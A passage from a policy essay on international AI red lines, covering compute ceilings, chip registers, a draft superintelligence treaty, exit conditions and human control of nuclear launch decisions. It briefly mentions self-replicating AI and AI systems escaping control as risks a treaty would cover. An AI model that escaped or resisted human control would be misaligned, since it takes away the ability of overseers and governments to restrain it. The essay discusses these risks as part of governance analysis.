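The experiments were single games between strangers who couldn't talk. Governments and companies can talk, and the nuclear threshold survived much larger conflicts of interest. In the 1950s NATO expected the Soviet Union to have stronger conventional forces in Europe, so a ban on all nuclear use suited the Soviet Union better than NATO. The experiments show that an obvious choice may not be enough without history or an agreement to support it, but they don't show that unequal interests make every limit fail.

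Almost any numerical limit would favor some AI companies over others. Suppose one company has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and its rival has used 8 × 10²⁵. Both might want some limit, but a limit of 10²⁶ would stop only the leader from repeating its last training run, while a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ would leave the leader ahead. They could settle this by negotiating.

Companies would still be tempted to break the ceiling after negotiating it. In the experiments, a player who expected the other to choose X always did best by choosing X too. But a company that expects its rival to respect a ceiling may do best by going 10% over it, because a slightly better model can win customers. This temptation is probably strongest when companies are nearly level. Stafford and colleagues, whose research Hatz reviews, combined features of arms races and patent races and found that closely matched competitors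 are particularly dangerous.

### Civilian and military uses in the same technology

A line on AI use could apply to a huge number of actors. Banks, hospitals, software companies and armies can all build on the same model. Open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, are only months behind the best models. An ability that a few companies control today may therefore be widely available within a year.

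Vaynman and Volpe explain why limits on such a technology are hard to negotiate. They compare 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and the economy use them. If outsiders can't tell the uses apart, a treaty needs close inspections. If the technology is also widely used, those inspections will expose secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

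| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to checking an agreement | Warships: agreements that avoid or restrict inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons: agreements almost always fail |

Inspectors had to enter civilian nuclear plants, because nobody could be sure from outside what the plants were for. But they could learn little there about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal commercial nuclear secrets. They did not mention any wider military risk, and they saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

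By the 1980s, many ordinary spacecraft could have damaged a satellite, so a ban on anti-satellite weapons would have required inspections. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian space systems, and the talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe think AI belongs in the same "dead zone" for arms control, where weapons are hard to tell apart from civilian technology and inspections would reveal too much.

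The argument is persuasive for AI in general, but it mostly concerns limits on having a technology. The nuclear threshold forbids only the use of nuclear weapons in war, so nobody has to inspect a power station to find out whether a government has kept to it. Vaynman and Volpe note that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 also covered only the battlefield use of gas and germs, which was the easiest part to observe. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons also banned possessing them but didn't provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. An AI agreement would be more promising if it covered only a similarly visible use, or one narrow activity such as the largest training runs.

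### How few can build the strongest models

Few companies can carry out those training runs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) observes that the strongest models come mostly from the United States and China, and that a small number of developers make the most important decisions about them. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada also train general-purpose models. By estimates available at the end of July 2026, neither had reached the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law begins to apply.

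The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Hatz describes proposals to control advanced chips much as governments control uranium and plutonium. However, factories make millions of AI chips, and most of these chips do ordinary commercial work.

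The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb also changes much less over time than the computation needed for a given AI ability. If that computation keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, and hardware prices stay constant, an ability that costs $1 billion to train now would cost about $125 million in two years and $16 million in four. Secrecy might slow the spread of such abilities, but probably not for long. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak even from a laboratory with comparable security.

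Governments can reduce the number of independent actors by controlling the companies in their territory. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the US government did this. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for voluntary early government access to top models and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

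The withdrawal is strong evidence that a government can stop a leading company quickly when the models run on the company's own computers. The same order could not have recalled weights that people had already downloaded. Only one government issued the order, so it doesn't show that the United States and China would enforce the same limit. A government that restrains its companies on one occasion may urge them to move faster at other times, especially if it thinks a rival country is catching up.

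Most other governments have much less influence over AI development. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer, including the European Union. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Across all twenty, only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law.

### Lines at the frontier and lines on everyday use

A ceiling on the largest training runs would at first apply to a handful of companies, most of them answerable to the US or Chinese government. The number of parties compares well with that for the nuclear threshold, but their interests make a ceiling harder to maintain. A nuclear power can go for decades without wanting to use a nuclear weapon, while a leading AI company expects to release a stronger model every few months, and its government may share the benefits.

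The group would also grow if the line stayed at a fixed level of ability, because more companies could reach that level each year. Regulators could keep raising the line so that it applied only to the leaders, but they would then give up control of abilities below it. A limit at the frontier is therefore most useful for gaining time, for example to prepare defences before an ability spreads.

Some limits on use also involve few actors. Only the nine nuclear-armed governments would have to keep a promise that humans alone will order nuclear strikes. A ban on using AI for fraud would apply to almost everyone, and people would break it every day, so it could never build up a record of complete abstention. It wouldn't need that record, because laws against fraud survive constant violations. Courts can punish each offender, and one person's fraud doesn't release everyone else from the rule.

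Schwab and colleagues found that the existing prohibitions in their sample dealt with what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do. They point out that rules on use take effect only after somebody has done harm. That may be tolerable for fraud, but not for a model that could help one person start a pandemic. Governments would have to act on that kind of danger while only a few companies had such models, and they might have only months before open-weight models caught up.

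## Lines that agreement, not physics, makes clear

In September 2025 campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI are too dangerous to permit. Its supporters came to include eleven Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state and ministers. The call itself named no specific line, but its website gave examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, and on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without permission.

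One of the organisers was Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, whose posts appear in *Charbel Raphael's Shortform* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied there that none of the lines seemed "very red" to him. In his view, a red line needs an identifiable threshold and a drastic response when somebody crosses it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had demanded that AI never lower the barriers to prohibited weapons. Habryka argued that the world had already crossed that line, because models gave people a little help with such weapons. He also saw no natural stopping point for self-replication, because models were gradually improving on the relevant tests.

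Segerie answered that if there is no natural threshold, governments should create one. His examples were aircraft and nuclear power stations, for which he said the line is a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. He would have accepted a limit ten times higher or lower, so long as there was a number. A treaty could state the principle, and a technical body could turn it into tests and update them.

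Habryka was right about most of the examples, which concern matters of degree. The main exception is the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. But the division of Korea supports Segerie's view that people can create a line. In August 1945, two American officers using a National Geographic map proposed dividing the country at the 38th parallel, which followed no river or provincial border. Soviet troops were already in Korea and the main American force was weeks away, yet the Soviet Union accepted the line and kept its occupation north of it. When North Korea's army invaded across the parallel in 1950, no one had to judge how large an advance would count as a violation.

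Segerie's own examples are less helpful. An aviation regulator can refuse to license an aircraft without guessing what other regulators will do, and it judges the risk from calculations and tests that the manufacturer must hand over. Governments watching a rival's AI project have no shared regulator and no right to see its tests. The 38th parallel didn't require either, because both armies could see which side of it they were on. A numerical limit for AI would have to be tied to something equally visible.

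### Schelling's devices for gradual acts

Schelling's "An Essay on Bargaining", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, explains why threats need clear limits. Once somebody has done what a threat was meant to prevent, carrying out the threat usually hurts both sides, so both would welcome an excuse to drop it. If the limit is vague, the offender can see in advance that there will be an excuse. Schelling therefore wanted threats to leave as little as possible to judgement.

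One way to make a line clear is to attach the threat to visible actions instead of intentions. For example, an agreement could prohibit taking chips out of a registered building, which a camera can record, instead of prohibiting attempts to build superintelligence, which depend on intent.

Even a public promise can be hard to judge if outsiders can't see what was done. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by having its attempts at tasks scored. People replying to Segerie disagreed about whether the company had given up anything or was mainly seeking good publicity. Segerie thought Anthropic should pause too, since its safety policy commits it to match a competitor's efforts to reduce risk, but he accepted that the wording didn't require a pause.

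Schelling also thought negotiators should accept arbitrary elements. An employer might treat a specified loss of stock as evidence of theft, although honest staff sometimes lose that much. Similarly, governments could treat an unexplained gap in a data centre's records as a breach if it exceeds a fixed size. The exact figure would be arbitrary, but it would have to be too small to hide a large training run. If a data centre has 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, 1% of a year's work is enough for a training run of about 10²⁵ operations. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴, the permitted gap would have to be below 0.1%.

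A third way to make a line clear is to penalise a step towards the harm instead of the harm itself, as with laws against carrying weapons. For AI, this would mean penalising anyone who owns a large unregistered cluster of chips, whatever the chips are doing. Some harmless owners would be penalised, but inspectors would no longer have to work out what a cluster was for.

Finally, Schelling proposed answering gradual acts with gradual penalties. A threat to end all foreign aid when a government misuses a little of it is hard to believe, because ending the aid would hurt both sides so much. A donor can believably threaten a small cut after each small misuse, and the first few cuts make the threat of later ones more credible. Schelling compared this to protecting a dog from a man who wants to kick it by punishing the man modestly for each step he takes towards the dog. He also saw that if the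 only penalty is large, an offender can advance in steps that are each too small to provoke it.

A country that supplies advanced chips could cut a buyer's next delivery by 1% for every 1% that an AI training run exceeded an agreed ceiling. A 10% overrun would then reduce the delivery by 10%, and nobody would have to decide whether the overrun justified ending all trade.

Smaller penalties don't solve the problem of enforcing a cutoff jointly, however. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, a witness needs to be 67% sure that the other witness will punish before doing so too. Dividing all the payoffs by ten leaves that figure unchanged, so two governments would hesitate over a small joint penalty as much as over a large one. But one government acting alone can more easily bear the losses from imposing a small penalty. This would work best against buyers who can't make the chips themselves. China,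 by contrast, could replace some of the lost deliveries with Huawei's chips.

Schelling applied the same idea to promises. Suppose two people each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does. Each may be tempted to let the other pay first and then not pay. If they split the money into many small gifts, neither ever risks more than one gift. The United States and China could likewise each open one data centre to the other's inspectors, and open more only if the first visits went well.

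### A draft treaty with numerical limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty published in November 2025, uses several of these devices. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a serious threat to human survival.

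The draft measures hardware in H100s, an Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site | Banned |

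DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train as the ceiling allows, and the largest Llama 3.1 model took 38 times as much. Scher and colleagues defend the low ceiling by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that a limit set too high could be disastrous.

The 16-chip rule penalises a preparatory act. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. An owner could therefore avoid monitoring by using a cluster of the permitted size, but a banned training run on it would be very slow.

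The main purpose of declarations and inspections is to give every government the same evidence. Suppose American intelligence estimates that a country has trained a model with 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and British intelligence estimates 0.9 × 10²⁴. Neither government can be sure that the other will support sanctions, and enforcement of the ceiling starts to weaken. Under the treaty, the country would have to declare its chips and give inspectors continuing access to them. If the inspectors sent one figure to every member at the same time, that figure would be a public signal, like the thermometer over Harvard Square.

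Alongside shared evidence, the draft gives special support to separate American and Chinese checks, because neither country would trust an inspector it did not control. This makes the treaty easier to accept but brings back part of the original problem, because the more each government relies on its own reading, the less it can predict how the other will respond to a borderline case. The two countries would also be the first members of the council that governs the treaty, so nobody above them could settle a disagreement about a reading.

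Another advantage of declarations is that they turn a question of amount into a question of kind. If inspectors found 5,000 chips at a site that was not on the register, they could report a breach without estimating what the chips had computed.

Nuclear inspections already work partly in this way. In September 2009 the American, French and British leaders announced that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant near Qom. The plant was not yet operating, and they did not have to show that it had made material for a bomb. But a register makes a clear line only if governments also agree on when something must go on it, and Iran disputed the timing. It said it did not yet have to declare the plant, citing an older rule that required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The International Atomic Energy Agency rejected this argument.

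Better algorithms are a harder problem for the draft. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match DeepSeek-R1 with about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the ceiling. An ability that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would then need approval to develop it. Negotiators could keep lowering the limits, but the rules would eventually cover ordinary home computers.

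The draft therefore also restricts research that would make AI more capable. This is the least clear of its lines. An engineer who makes a chatbot cheaper to run may also have found a way to train a stronger one, and inspectors would depend mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find out. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They regard the ban as regrettable but unavoidable.

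They also say that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In late November, about five weeks before the red-lines call's deadline, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within another year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

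### Deciding when to relax a limit

Governments that agreed to a ceiling would also want to know when it would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for precedents in eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment. None stated what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. They mostly set out how a country could leave early.

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by several standards. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the danger has fallen, and verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met. He also considers how much freedom a condition leaves each country and whether earlier treaties have used something similar. The table gives his ratings for accuracy and verifiability.

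| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High |
| Society and safety research are better prepared | High | Medium |
| A country withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low |

Choosing when to end a limit is difficult in the same way as choosing where to set it. Everyone can recognise a date, but it can arrive without AI having become safer, and developers who expect the treaty to expire can spend the last year preparing to race. Governments could instead end the limit once they are better prepared, which is what they want, but they would argue about whether they had achieved it. A period without incidents is easier to check, but somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

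Finke recommends a limit that would apply for five years, while a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

A country could also leave by giving four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on how long members would have to respond if a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips to catch up and started building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. The notice period also helps make the line clear, because a government that wants to leave openly has to announce it before exceeding the ceiling.

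Countries can still dispute an announcement. North Korea said in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many of the treaty's members still don't accept that its withdrawal was valid. Partly because of such disputes, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up. He also cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars.

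### Keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons human

There is already some official agreement on one line in the red-lines call. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that humans alone must make this decision, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The rule prohibits a kind of act, and only the nine governments with nuclear weapons could break it.

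Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons by itself. They have not, however, formally committed to renouncing it. Disavowing it is easy partly because a leader who hands this decision to a machine gives up enormous power. Keeping the decision with people also protects each country from its own computers' mistakes, whether or not its rivals do the same.

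The strongest temptation to automate a launch probably comes from the fear that an enemy's first strike will kill everyone with authority to retaliate. Soviet leaders had this fear in the 1980s, and by later accounts, Soviet designers considered making retaliation fully automatic. They settled on Perimeter, a system that left the final step to a few officers in a deep bunker. It entered service in about 1985, and the Western public learned of it only in 1993. If the Soviet Union had chosen the automatic version, its rivals might not have known. Even a launch might not have revealed the breach, because a nuclear explosion looks the same whether a person or a computer ordered it.

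The 2024 statement is also narrow. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that it covers only the decision to use the weapons and leaves out AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the network that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders. Militaries are already adding AI to the work around that decision. In March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission of analysing vast streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options written by an algorithm.

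Suppose warning software reports a 98% chance that missiles are on their way and lists three possible responses. A president with six minutes to decide picks the first. Under the 2024 wording, a human made the decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise of human control over every action critical to informing and carrying out such a decision. Letting software write the list might break that promise. Two governments could both promise human control and disagree about whether this president had exercised it.

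In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University addressed this problem in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. As AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports, Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the US and China can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. He also proposes that AI never attack nuclear command systems autonomously. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure.

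The victim of an autonomous cyberattack may notice that the ban has been breached, which gives the ban one advantage over the rule about launch decisions. But the victim might not be able to tell whether somebody ordered the attack or a program malfunctioned. Jiang therefore also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. Some experts doubt that it would help, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing line when a Chinese balloon flew over the United States in 2023. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

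Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington. The Chinese account affirmed that AI must stay under human control. The American account announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification. She compares them with Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid misunderstandings. The new arrangements could give the two governments a place to work out a definition, but they don't yet set a shared limit.

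Schelling's advice about visible deeds suggests what a definition might look like. Governments could agree that two officers must each complete part of a launch by hand, that no cable connects the warning computers to the launch equipment, and that someone who has examined the original sensor data must brief the leader. They could demonstrate these procedures to each other without revealing their codes. This would show that the human procedure existed, but couldn't prove there was no secret way around it.

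### Erosion by small steps

The main objection to negotiated lines is that opponents will probe their edges and wear them down. In *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman describes crises in which each state looks for gains that stop just short of the other's red line. In 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin without attacking the Western troops there. The Western powers then flew in supplies, and the Soviet Union could have stopped the flights only by shooting down aircraft.

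Altman finds that opponents can most easily get around red lines that are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. The table compares the nuclear threshold and three AI lines on these four weaknesses.

| Line | Arbitrary | Imprecise | Hard to verify | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons in war | No | Very slightly | No | Allows threats and conventional war |
| No training above 10²⁴ operations | Yes | Slightly | Yes, without inspectors | Allows better algorithms |
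| No more than 16 chips together outside monitored sites | Yes | Slightly | Yes, for small sites | Allows many small clusters |
| Only humans decide on nuclear use | No | Yes | Yes | Allows AI to shape warnings and advice |

A company could test the 16-chip rule by putting 16 chips in each of ten neighbouring buildings. Inspectors would have to decide whether the cables between the buildings made them one cluster. If they allowed this, the next company might try twenty buildings. A ceiling on training computation could rise in the same way. If each new model used 10% more than the last and nobody objected, ten models would raise the effective ceiling by a factor of 2.6.

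David Manheim, writing on LessWrong, argues that AI policy already has this habit of drawing lines that nobody can enforce. He retells an old joke in which the managers of a reservoir that is running dry move the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down another five feet and call it "restructuring the baseline". Anthropic gave his complaint some support in 2026, when it replaced its threshold for automated research within months of struggling to rule out that a model had crossed the old one. But Anthropic could change its policy alone, while a party to a treaty would need the others' consent to change a number. A treaty can also schedule revisions, as Finke proposes, so that a new number needn't look like giving in.

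The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that numerical limits can achieve a lot even as they erode. It limited new warships other than battleships and aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons. Navies soon built cruisers of almost exactly that size, and Japan and Italy built some that were heavier. But the treaty stopped an expensive race to build battleships, and its limits lasted until Japan's withdrawal took effect at the end of 1936. Fourteen years of partial restraint would be a considerable achievement for AI, because a few years might be enough to prepare defences.

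Negotiators can also leave a margin for small breaches. If they set a ceiling at a tenth of the computation they consider dangerous, a party would need about 24 successive increases of 10% to reach the dangerous level, which leaves time for gradual penalties to work. But a wide margin forbids a lot of useful and probably harmless training, which would give the parties a stronger reason to cheat and a better argument that their small breach didn't matter.

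States also probe lines that aren't arbitrary. Borders are among the clearest lines, yet Altman counted 112 occasions between 1918 and 2016 when a state simply seized territory, and only 13 when a public threat made another state give it up. In later work, he found that attempts to conquer whole countries became much rarer after 1945, while seizures of small areas continued. The rule against conquest thus kept much of its force, even though states continued to test its limits.

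This is the most encouraging reply to the objection, but it applies less well to AI. A country that loses a small island can still defend the rest of its territory. If a single training run produced a system that nobody could control, enforcement might come too late. Small breaches of an AI ceiling are therefore tolerable only while the ceiling is well below the dangerous level, and nobody yet knows where that level is.
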